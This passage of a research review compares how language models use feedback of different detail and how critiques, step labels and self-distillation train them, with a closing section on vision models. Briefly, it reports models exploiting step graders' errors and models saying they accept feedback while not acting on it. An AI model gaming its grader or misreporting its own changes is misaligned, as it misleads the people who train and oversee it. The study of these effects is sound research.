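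Lee and colleagues conclude instead that models can repair their answers but cannot tell what to repair, because in their view the checklist shows only which elements need revision. However, most of the problems came without a checklist, so the researchers had language models draft one from the reference answer, and an item written that way can reveal part of the answer. In a further test, models received feedback on only half of the checklist items for each answer. They fixed what the feedback covered but struggled with the other half.

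### Saying "wrong", naming the problem or stating the fix

The most direct comparison of the three levels comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted known errors in good answers, so that they could tell whether a revision had removed them. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mainly about software and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each:

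- In one, it reversed a cause and its effect.
- In another, it deleted an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive users.
- In a third, it replaced a name or number with a related but wrong one.
- In the last, it inverted a piece of logic, for example by changing "True" to "False".

Gemini also wrote three short comments on each error in the style of a hurried user. One stated the fix, one named the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. For an inverted condition, its instructions suggested "It should be True, not False", "Check your if statement" and "Nope". Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the flawed answers with one of these comments or with none. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had removed the error. It always saw the comment that stated the fix, even when the reviser had not.

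People who checked samples of this work agreed that 59 of 64 altered answers to the difficult questions were wrong. Their judgments of the revisions matched the judge's well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The table shows the percentage of planted errors each model removed.

| Reviser | No feedback | Says it is wrong | Names the problem | States the fix |
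|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

Stating the fix resolved about 9 to 32% more cases than giving no feedback. Naming the problem resolved about 6 to 17% more, and saying only that there was a problem resolved about 3 to 10% more. Naming the problem therefore improved on a bare verdict by about 3 points for Gemini and 6 for Qwen. Stating the fix instead of only naming the problem added another 15 points for Qwen.

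Qwen gained more points than Gemini at every level, but it also had far more errors to remove. Naming the problem removed nearly half of the errors that Gemini made without feedback, and about a third of Qwen's. As in the coding tests, the stronger model made better use of feedback that left some of the work to it.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of telling a model where its error is than they might seem. "Check your if statement" is a pointer, but "That's backward", another suggested comment at the same level, is a diagnosis. Once a model knows it has reversed a cause and its effect, the fix is obvious. Planted errors are also easier than many real ones, because each is a small change to an otherwise good answer and the model did not arrive at it through its own reasoning.

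A bare verdict did not help with every kind of error. When Gemini was told only that it was wrong, the share of reversed causes it corrected fell from 84.8% to 79.6%, but there were only about 100 such questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used comments from real conversations. Gemini resolved 89% of the problems users had raised with these comments and 70% without them, while Qwen resolved 53% with them and 26% without. The judge's decisions agreed only weakly with people's here (kappa of 0.24), so these figures are much less certain.

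The study also found a weakness in verdicts from AI judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of revisions in which only the one written with feedback had removed the planted error. It preferred the corrected answer in 81% of pairs when Qwen wrote the revisions, but in only 55% when Gemini 3 Flash, a model closer to its own ability, wrote them. An AI judge may therefore be least reliable on the faults that a model of similar ability can't find alone, which are the ones where outside feedback can help most.

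### Good feedback that models fail to use

In the table above, Qwen left about a fifth of the errors in place even when a comment stated the fix. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied this kind of failure by giving models up to ten rounds of feedback on each wrong answer. There were three levels:

1. The model learns only that its answer is wrong.
2. The model itself sees the correct answer, and a worked solution where one exists, and writes feedback on its own attempt. It then tries again with the feedback but without the answer.
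3. A different model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the feedback from the same information.

Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine tasks, including mathematics, science questions, trivia and multiplication. Because of cost, they compared the feedback levels only on the Llama models. On competition mathematics problems, the third level gave final scores 27 to 33 points higher than the verdict. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was only 7 to 13 points. A model told that its answer is wrong could in principle try the options one by one, but they found that models often kept returning to the same one or two.

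Even with the best feedback, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the expected ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal model that acted on all the feedback it received. The best models ended 15 to 25% below this ceiling on the competition problems and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. For four of the tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the questions that the Claude models never solved by cause of failure. It attributed 63 to 100% of these cases, depending on the task and the version of Claude, to the model failing to apply clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these classifications.

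The feedback in the study did much more than direct the model's attention. In one example, a man has 58 golf balls, loses 23, and then loses 2 more. The model subtracts the 2 from 58 instead of from 35. The feedback identifies the mistake and gives the correct step, subtracting 2 from 35, so the model only has to do the final subtraction. A lack of information therefore probably doesn't explain most of the remaining errors.

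Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations for why models resist feedback. Models were not noticeably more resistant on questions that needed more reasoning steps, or on questions about well-known people and things, where they might be expected to hold on to facts that appeared often in training. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the failures do not come from a shared set of hard questions. When asked, the models said more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and would update their view, but they often failed to update it.

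The one factor that did predict resistance was confidence. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that reached the same final result. If a share *P*ᵢ of the probability falls in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ.

Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer and rises as the answers vary. Feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers at low entropy and 40 to 80% of them at high entropy. But the relationship may be partly circular, because the researchers sampled the answers after the model had read the feedback. A model that repeats its old mistake every time therefore has low entropy and no improvement by definition.

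Making the models' answers more random helped little by itself. Adding a rule that discarded answers already known to be wrong helped more, but accuracy still stayed below the ceiling.

Models newer than Claude 3.7 do not always level off so early. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% after five rounds when told which checklist items it had failed. When Yen and colleagues gave seven models a verdict on each requirement in a set of instruction-following tasks, all seven solved at least 93% of the tasks within five attempts.

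Current models still fail to act on feedback, though. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions by whether they did what the feedback asked. By its classification, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs who had to decline unrelated questions. After feedback that it should have declined to discuss whether AI makes painting irrelevant, it argued the point again in every revision and changed only the side job it recommended. Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

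### What a critic who knows the answer gives away

A critic who has the rubric or the solution may reveal part of the answer as well as where to look. This is the main weakness of the evidence for informative feedback, and it most affects the doubling in Yen and colleagues' specialist tasks.

The critics who only asked questions seem at first to offer some protection. The three models that received questions repaired 70 to 75% of the failed requirements, nearly as many as the two that received instructions. The form of the critique also doesn't explain the gain from showing critics the rubric, since these three models received questions either way and still repaired 28 to 42 percentage points more when the critic could see it.

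But a question can contain the answer. In a task about reviewing a podcast, the rubric required the model to label problems on a three-tier scale and not to rewrite passages with serious ethical concerns. GPT-5.2, acting as its own critic with the rubric in view, asked whether the labels followed "the expected three-level scheme" and which passages were too high-stakes for "script-ready replacement lines". Both questions reveal what the rubric requires. This is often unavoidable because many requirements concern something missing from the response, and a critic can't point to a missing sentence without saying something about what it should contain.

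Researchers usually guard against leaks by removing the final answer from the feedback. Jiang and colleagues did this but kept the intermediate steps, as the golf example shows. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) uses the same method and counts feedback as a leak only if it explicitly states the correct answer. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) describes a broader check, in which a separate model looked for leaked information by comparing the teacher model's feedback with the solution and the student model's answer. Teachers that had seen the answer or the solution leaked more than those that had seen neither, and the difference was largest for the smaller teachers.

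Telling a critic not to reveal the answer is probably not enough to keep it out of the critique. *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a 2026 study of involuntary leakage, found that seven models leaked traces of a secret word into their stories, and that telling them to hide the word reduced the leakage but did not end it. Short jokes hardly leaked. If critiques behave like stories, a long critique is riskier than "check step 4", which has little room for anything except the location.

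An experiment could have a critic with the rubric choose one numbered passage and send the model only its number. In a control condition, the model would receive a random number instead, much as Tyen and colleagues restarted solutions from random steps. Yen, Lee, Don-Yehiya, Jiang and their colleagues used no such control, so their studies show that informed feedback helps, but not how much of the help comes from knowing where to look.

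Automatic checkers avoid the problem in another way, by having no answer to leak. In *FMC*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 translate competition mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements. When a translation broke Lean's rules, the model tried again, with or without Lean's error messages. In the run with messages, 6 of 57 problems failed the first check, and 4 of these passed on the second try. In the run without messages, 5 failed and 3 then passed. Reporting the precise errors therefore made almost no difference. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model may have found the messages hard to interpret, or the few remaining problems may have been badly posed.

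Written reasons did better in the same study. Some translations passed Lean's checks but did not mean the same as the original problem. When DeepSeek-R1 received a short explanation of the mismatch, 8 of these translations passed on the second try, compared with none when it tried again without one. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations itself by comparing the original problem with a translation back into ordinary language, so it had no correct version to leak. However, it also judged the second tries, and in a separate check only about 70% of the translations it approved were right, so some of the eight may be wrong.

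## Training on located criticism compared with training on a score

Training a model on feedback may produce gains that transfer to new problems, whereas feedback given in a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers first compared scoring the final answer with scoring each step.

### Step labels that also locate the mistake

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two. People read model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect one. Each label is a verdict on one step, but together the labels also show where the first mistake is. For the counting problem with the wrong answer 250, the labelers would approve steps 1 to 3 and reject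 step 4.

The researchers used these labels to train reward models, which grade solutions. The process-supervised grader estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the results. A 12-step solution in which every step scores 99% gets 89% overall. If one step drops to 10%, the whole solution drops to 9%. The grader then picked the best of many solutions that another model had written.

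The process-supervised grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. It beat the outcome-supervised grader regardless of how many solutions they had to choose from. It also did better on recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Given 100 solutions to each exam question, it picked a correct one for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

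The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Their large process-supervised grader replaced the human labelers and gave the same solutions either step labels or a single verdict. Step labels produced better graders at every amount of data. Training on automated checks of the final answer produced the worst graders, partly because those checks approve solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The large grader's verdicts avoided much of that problem but still produced worse graders than its step labels did, which is good evidence that showing where the errors were helped.

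Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that process supervision and outcome supervision gave similar final accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference from their own results to scale, since in their data a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. However, they used the labels to train only the graders, not the model that wrote the solutions.

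Later work has found problems with using step graders to train the solver. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that step graders typically fail on math problems harder than those in the standard training sets, and do worse than language models prompted to critique each step.

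Human step labels may also be less necessary than they seemed. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader that reasons about a solution before judging it and earns a reward only if its overall verdict is right. The grader also gets better at checking individual steps, because accurate checking leads to accurate verdicts.

### Turning criticism into better first attempts

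Written criticism can train the solver itself. Because rewarding both attempts had mostly improved the revision, Song and colleagues developed a method called self-distillation, which trains the model to produce the improved answer when it sees only the question:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0.
2. A critic writes a critique of each failed attempt.
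3. The model reads the problem, its attempt and the critique, and writes a new solution that doesn't mention the critique.
4. The checker scores the new solution. The software subtracts the average score of the first attempts.
5. If the result is positive, training makes the model more likely to write the new solution in response to the problem alone. If it is negative, training makes that less likely.

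Suppose one of eight first attempts succeeds, for an average score of 0.125. Subtracting that average from each revision's score gives 0.875 for a success and −0.125 for a failure. Comparing revisions with the first attempts matters when the critiques work well, because if every revision succeeded and the software compared them with each other, each would get zero and the model would learn nothing.

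Song and colleagues also tried feedback prediction, in which the model learns to predict what the critic will write about its attempts. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the learner and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. The score-only baseline was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, without feedback. The third results column is for a model that practiced revising with critiques but was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

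| Task | Before training | Score only | Critiques, ordinary training | Critiques, self-distillation | Critiques, feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

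The model kept what it had learned from the critiques. On two of the puzzles, self-distillation scored more than twice as high as score-only training. On Binary Matrix, ordinary training with critiques was enough without self-distillation. But these results show near transfer, to new puzzles of the kinds the model had practiced. On mathematics tests drawn from a different collection of problems than the training set, the gains over score-only training were only 2 to 4 percentage points.

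A writing test used tasks that differed more from the training tasks. The model trained on stories, then wrote other kinds of text, which an AI judge rated from 1 to 10. It scored 6.71 after self-distillation and 5.92 after score-only training.

These critiques did much more than locate errors. The critic was told to analyze each step, give concrete hints and end by stating whether the attempt was correct. In one Shortest Path example, the model wrongly concluded that no route existed. The critique identified a move the model had overlooked and listed every square on the route, so the model only had to turn the list into directions.

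When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, self-distillation worked much less well. The extra content of the critiques therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from locating the error rather than explaining or fixing it.

### Why a critique can speed up learning

Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason why training on scores is slow when a model rarely succeeds. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt adds its reward times *g* to the weight update, where *g* measures how small changes to the weights would affect the probability of that attempt. A failed attempt has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the update.

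Let ε be the share of attempts that succeed. The average contribution is ε times the average of *g* among successes. The typical size of a contribution (its root mean square) is √ε times the root mean square of *g* among successes. Dividing the average by the typical size gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √ε.

The number of attempts needed just to learn whether to move the weights forward or backward in that direction grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is at least proportional to 1/ε. Llama's initial success rate ε was 3.4% on Shortest Path, which makes 1/ε about 29, and 0.1% on Binary Matrix, which makes it about 1,000.

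On Shortest Path, Song and colleagues saw a model trained only on scores get stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle. If all the attempts in a group give the same wrong answer, they get the same reward, and GRPO provides no learning signal. A critique that identifies an overlooked move lets the model learn from its first failure.

Song and colleagues then prove that feedback prediction changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare successes would barely affect. The proof assumes that:

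- all attempts come from the model as it was before training;
- a simplified model, in which a score computed from learned features determines how likely each answer is, can stand in for a real one;
- the critiques vary enough to carry information about the neglected parts of the representation.

The theorem shows that the representation changes, but not that the model solves more problems as a result. It also does not assume that the critiques are accurate, so a consistently wrong critic could change the representation too. The theorem explains how written feedback can provide a learning signal when scores provide almost none, but whether that signal improves the model depends on the critic.

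### Using the same model as the teacher

Instead of having the model write a new solution, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have it reread the old one. A copy of the model that has seen the feedback acts as a teacher. For each token of the original attempt, the software compares how likely the teacher and the student would be to write it:

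*A*ₜ = log P(token *t* | question, feedback, earlier tokens) − log P(token *t* | question, earlier tokens).

Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. In one example, the model wrote a program that listed the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." If that feedback reduced the teacher's probability for a faulty token from 80% to 10%, the token's value would be ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. A token whose probability didn't change would get 0. The feedback describes a problem without giving its location, but the changes in the teacher's probabilities show where it is. GRPO would give every token in the program the same value.

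Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems. The feedback was an error message or a failed test, often identifying the line or input that caused the failure. If the model had solved the same problem in another attempt, the teacher could see that solution too. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

The solutions helped a good deal. In a shorter run, the model reached 39.9% when the teacher was given only the error messages, 42.6% when it was given only the solutions, and 48.3% when it was given both. The error messages, which are the part of the feedback closest to a pointer, therefore did no better alone than GRPO's final result.

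The gain on programming problems is also weak evidence of transfer. The researchers held back some of the tests for each problem, but apparently not whole problems, so the model was graded on tasks it had practiced. The feedback did not make the model better at unfamiliar tasks. Its average on general tests of knowledge, writing and following instructions fell slightly, from 43.5 to 42.4, compared with a fall to 41.8 under GRPO, which trains on scores.

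The benefit also depended on the model being trained. Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, self-distillation did worse than GRPO. The model serves as its own teacher, so one that interprets feedback poorly will also teach poorly.

### Matching the feedback to the student's own steps

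Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback for training Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems: a pass-or-fail score, a reference solution shown to the teacher, and a step-by-step critique shown to the teacher. A larger model wrote the critiques with the reference solution in view. It copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty ones, so the corrections appeared only where the student went wrong.

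The student then answered 30 new problems 12 times each, without feedback.

| Training feedback | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail score | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Correction of the faulty steps | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

Training on the located correction led to four more solved problems than training on the reference solution, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used these same 30 problems to choose the best point in training for each measure, which tends to inflate all the results. The gap between the two kinds of detailed feedback and the score is larger, but the training method changed along with the feedback.

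Kara and Ersoy's analysis of individual tokens suggests why placement might matter. With a reference solution, the teacher disagreed with the student almost everywhere, even when the student's solution was entirely correct, because a reference solution uses different wording and may take a different route. With the step-by-step critique, they disagreed mostly around the mistake.

When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" instead of copying the step, the teacher again disfavored the student's correct work. A short pointer may therefore work badly in this kind of training even when it is accurate, because the teacher needs the critique to include the student's own text.

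*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that the full solution is the easiest information to obtain but the least useful to show the teacher. It rates critiques matched to the student's errors as much more useful, but its figures for these critiques come from a small experiment by Kara and Ersoy.

### What the location adds to the explanation

A teacher model with the correct solution does not necessarily identify where the student went wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, in which AI judges had marked the faulty sentences. It measured how strongly the teacher's predictions changed just after the first mistake, compared with sound passages in the same solution.

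For Qwen3-1.7B on the logic puzzles, showing the teacher the reference solution produced no useful reaction, as the change was 0.17 standard deviations smaller at the mistake than elsewhere. When the teacher saw a critique by GPT-5.2, the change was 0.75 standard deviations larger at the mistake than elsewhere, and the teacher became less likely to repeat the student's error. GPT-5.2 wrote the critique using the same reference solution, and the critique helped because GPT-5.2 had compared the two solutions to find the mistake. A teacher that only rereads the student's work doesn't make that comparison.

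*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Given the correct solution, the teacher identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained a mistake. But it was better at continuing from a mistake to the right answer, probably because it could follow the given solution.

Each critique in Maniparambil and colleagues' study quoted the faulty sentence and gave a reason why it was wrong. The quotation is a pointer and the reason is a diagnosis, so testing them separately comes unusually close to this report's central comparison. The quotation mainly made the teacher react in the right place, while the reason mainly made it disfavor the error. A pointer may therefore show a model which part of its work to change but not how to change it. However, this test measured the signal available for training, not how well a model performed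 after training on the quotation or the reason alone.

The critic's ability made a large difference. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a real mistake in 57% to 67% of the wrong solutions. Qwen3-1.7B, criticizing its own work with the same reference solution, did so in only 18% to 21%, and its critiques gave a much weaker signal. An overseer who can't find the mistakes would probably also give a weak signal.

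Critiques also made the teacher more likely to stop and reconsider. On the logic puzzles, its most likely next word became "Wait", "But" or a similar word at 23.9% of the positions examined after a mistake, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With the reference solution, the rate was 4.9% after both mistakes and sound sentences.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty, which could leave it confidently wrong. Suppressing them is not always harmful, though. On science questions, where the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts, Hübotter and colleagues' models used fewer of these expressions than models trained with GRPO, wrote answers less than a third as long, and were more accurate overall.

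### Feedback aimed at the wrong fault

Training on located feedback carries its own risk, because a model can learn from a misdiagnosis. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, trained four small models, with 1 to 3.8 billion weights, on physics problems. GPT-4o compared each attempt with the correct solution, found the first faulty step and classified the error. Its feedback depended on the type:

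- If the model had misread the problem, the feedback told it to reread the question and correct its understanding.
- If it had applied the wrong concept, the feedback supplied the relevant law or formula.
- If it had miscalculated, the feedback explained the error using the output of a program that did the calculation correctly.

The reward for a revised solution also depended on where its first error occurred. A solution with *n* steps and its first error at step *e* earned *e*/(*n* + 1). For example, a 12-step solution earned 0.31 if its first error was at step 4 and 0.85 if it was at step 11.

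Models trained with feedback averaged 54% to 64% across five sets of physics problems when tested without feedback, up from 33% to 51% before training. Training on preferences between good and faulty solutions, a form of verdict, gave 38% to 52%. This is weak evidence against verdicts because the preference training went through the problems once, while the training with feedback went through them 60 times.

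Some kinds of error made up a larger share of the wrong answers on a set of 370 problems. Misread questions rose from 7.9% to 12.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Misapplied concepts rose from 38.6% to 66.1% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 50.8% to 56.7% for Phi 3.5 Mini.

Every model gave fewer wrong answers after training, so a type of error could make up a larger share of them without becoming more common. Multiplying each share by the number of wrong answers suggests that Qwen's conceptual errors increased from about 99 to 123. Llama's misreadings barely changed, going from about 21 to 24, and Phi's conceptual errors fell from about 125 to 98.

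Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that feedback aimed at the wrong source of failure led the models to introduce new errors. That is plausible, but they did not deliberately misdirect any feedback or test the three types separately. Feedback on calculations, the type closest to a full correction, had the most consistent results, reducing the share of calculation errors for three of the four models. Telling a model to reread the question, which is closer to a pointer, had the least consistent results.

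### Learning when to ignore guidance

If guidance is sometimes wrong, a model needs to resist bad advice while still benefiting from good advice. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models a useful plan (a "workflow"), a plausible but misleading one, or none before tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and tool use. Useful plans helped in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and type of task, and misleading plans hurt in all 12. With a misleading plan, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score in mathematics fell from 76.7% to 33.3%.

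The researchers then trained two smaller models using only misleading plans. The models first imitated successful solutions that departed from the plan, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded success at the task whether or not they followed the plan. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-4B on a mathematics competition and Qwen3.5-9B on a simulated shopping task.

| Training | Mathematics, no plan | Mathematics, good plan | Mathematics, misleading plan | Shopping, no plan | Shopping, good plan | Shopping, misleading plan |
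|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 15.4 |
| Imitation | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Imitation made both models much more resistant to misleading plans, but the mathematics model stopped benefiting from good ones. Reinforcement learning restored some of that benefit, but also much of the harm from misleading plans. The mathematics model then scored 16.7 points lower with a misleading plan than with no plan, compared with 20 points lower before any training. These scores come from 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The shopping model remained resistant to misleading plans and kept a small benefit from good ones.

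The choice of training examples helps explain the trade-off. When every plan in training is bad, a model that ignores all plans behaves the same as one that ignores only bad plans, so training can't favor the more selective model. Including good plans might fix this.

Some of the resistance carried over to other sources of advice without further training. Wang and colleagues had four copies of the mathematics model work on problems together and counted how often one copy's message changed another's answer. Before training, these messages changed two answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. After imitation they corrected 11 answers and made one wrong, and after reinforcement learning they corrected five and made three wrong. The gain was smaller in a test with misleading notes about past events, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 14.4% after imitation, still well below the 28.9%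 the same trained model scored without notes.

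## Training vision models to look where people look

The written feedback in the language-model experiments usually combined a pointer with an explanation or a fix. Vision researchers have tested feedback that is closer to a pointer alone. A person marks the part of a picture that matters for the answer, and training penalizes the model for relying on other parts. This approach, called explanation supervision, builds on methods that estimate which parts of an input explain a model's output. The model is also trained on the right answers in the usual way, so the benefit of the marks is any improvement over that training alone. The model gets no marks on new pictures, so any gain on them counts as transfer.

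### Penalizing dependence on the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the training of small neural networks. For one training image, the quantity that training tries to minimize, called the loss, is

loss = −Σₖ *y*ₖ log *ŷ*ₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)/∂*x*ⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

- The first term concerns right answers. *ŷ*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to label *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The term falls to zero as the model becomes certain of the right label.
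- The second term concerns right reasons. *A*ⱼ is 1 if someone has marked pixel *j* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's output would change if the value *x*ⱼ of that pixel changed slightly, so depending on a marked pixel raises the loss.
- The third term keeps the model's weights θᵢ small, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

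The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The marks show only what to ignore. Ross and colleagues chose not to require large derivatives in the relevant places, because a confident model's output may barely change when a relevant pixel does.

The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

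Marks can also greatly reduce the amount of training data a network needs. In a set of tiny artificial images, either of two patterns was enough to identify the class. A network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the penalty covered every pixel outside the simpler pattern.

In both tests, the researchers had built the patterns into the images, so they knew exactly what to mark. The digits didn't need human marks. Ross and colleagues trained one network, then penalized a second for depending on the pixels the first had depended on most, and the second also overcame the gray squares. They also note that penalizing dependence on every pixel can improve results on new data. A gain from explanation supervision therefore doesn't by itself show that the marks were in the right places.

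### Ranking the regions of a picture

Systems that answer questions about pictures can take a different kind of shortcut. If most of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" whenever someone asks about the color of bananas, without using the picture. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to prevent this with records of where people had looked. To make the records, people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. These records covered about 6% of the data.

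Their method, HINT, gives each region of a picture two importance scores. The human score is *E*ᵢₙ / (*E*ᵢₙ + *E*ₒᵤₜ), where *E*ᵢₙ is the average human attention inside the region and *E*ₒᵤₜ is the average outside it. The model's score, α, adds up the derivatives of the right answer's score with respect to the features of the region. The two kinds of score have different scales, so HINT compares only the order in which they rank the regions:

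loss = Σ |α(*r*′) − α(*r*)| + λ × (ordinary loss for wrong answers).

The sum covers every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order to people. Suppose someone asks what color the bananas are, and the scores (invented here) are as follows:

| Region | Human score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Produce stand | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shopper | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model ranks the bananas below the stand, which adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the loss, and below the shopper, which adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It ranks the stand above the shopper, as people do, so that pair adds nothing and the total is 0.5. If training raises the model's score for the bananas to 0.6, the total falls to zero.

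Many of these systems have a built-in attention mechanism that gives each region a weight. Selvaraju and colleagues trained those weights to match human attention and tested the model on VQA-CP, where the common answers differ from those in training. Its accuracy was 39.37%, compared with 39.49% for the original model and 46.73% with HINT. A region with a high attention weight can still have little effect on the answer, depending on how later parts of the network use it. The researchers measured each region's effect on the answer by hiding regions one at a time, and these effects had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for the derivatives that HINT uses.

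### The same gain from irrelevant regions

Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a related method from the same year, penalizes a model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does. It also penalizes the model if the region that most influences the right answer supports a wrong answer more strongly. HINT and SCR each raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points.

Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT and SCR both worked just as well with irrelevant or random regions. They also measured accuracy on the training questions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. A model without either method got 40.1% on the test and 84.0% on the training questions.

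| Regions that training emphasized | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Test accuracy showed no statistically significant differences between the kinds of region, and models trained on relevant regions and those trained on random regions were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

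Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that the extra training kept the models from fitting the training data so closely. The fall in training accuracy fits this explanation. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training data, but "yes" is more common in the test, so a model does better on the test if it becomes less biased toward "no". Almost all of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions. HINT with human regions raised accuracy on these from 41.1% to 65.2%, and random regions raised it to about 67%. On questions with numerical answers, which often require finding and counting objects, HINT raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%.

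To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the regions with a penalty for giving any answer a high score, whether it was right or wrong. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about what either method had achieved with human guidance.

HINT had some effect on which regions the model used. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most affected the answer was among the three most relevant according to people. By this measure, HINT with human regions did better than HINT with irrelevant or random ones, but only 29.76% of its correct answers were properly grounded. For SCR, the figure was 19.78%.

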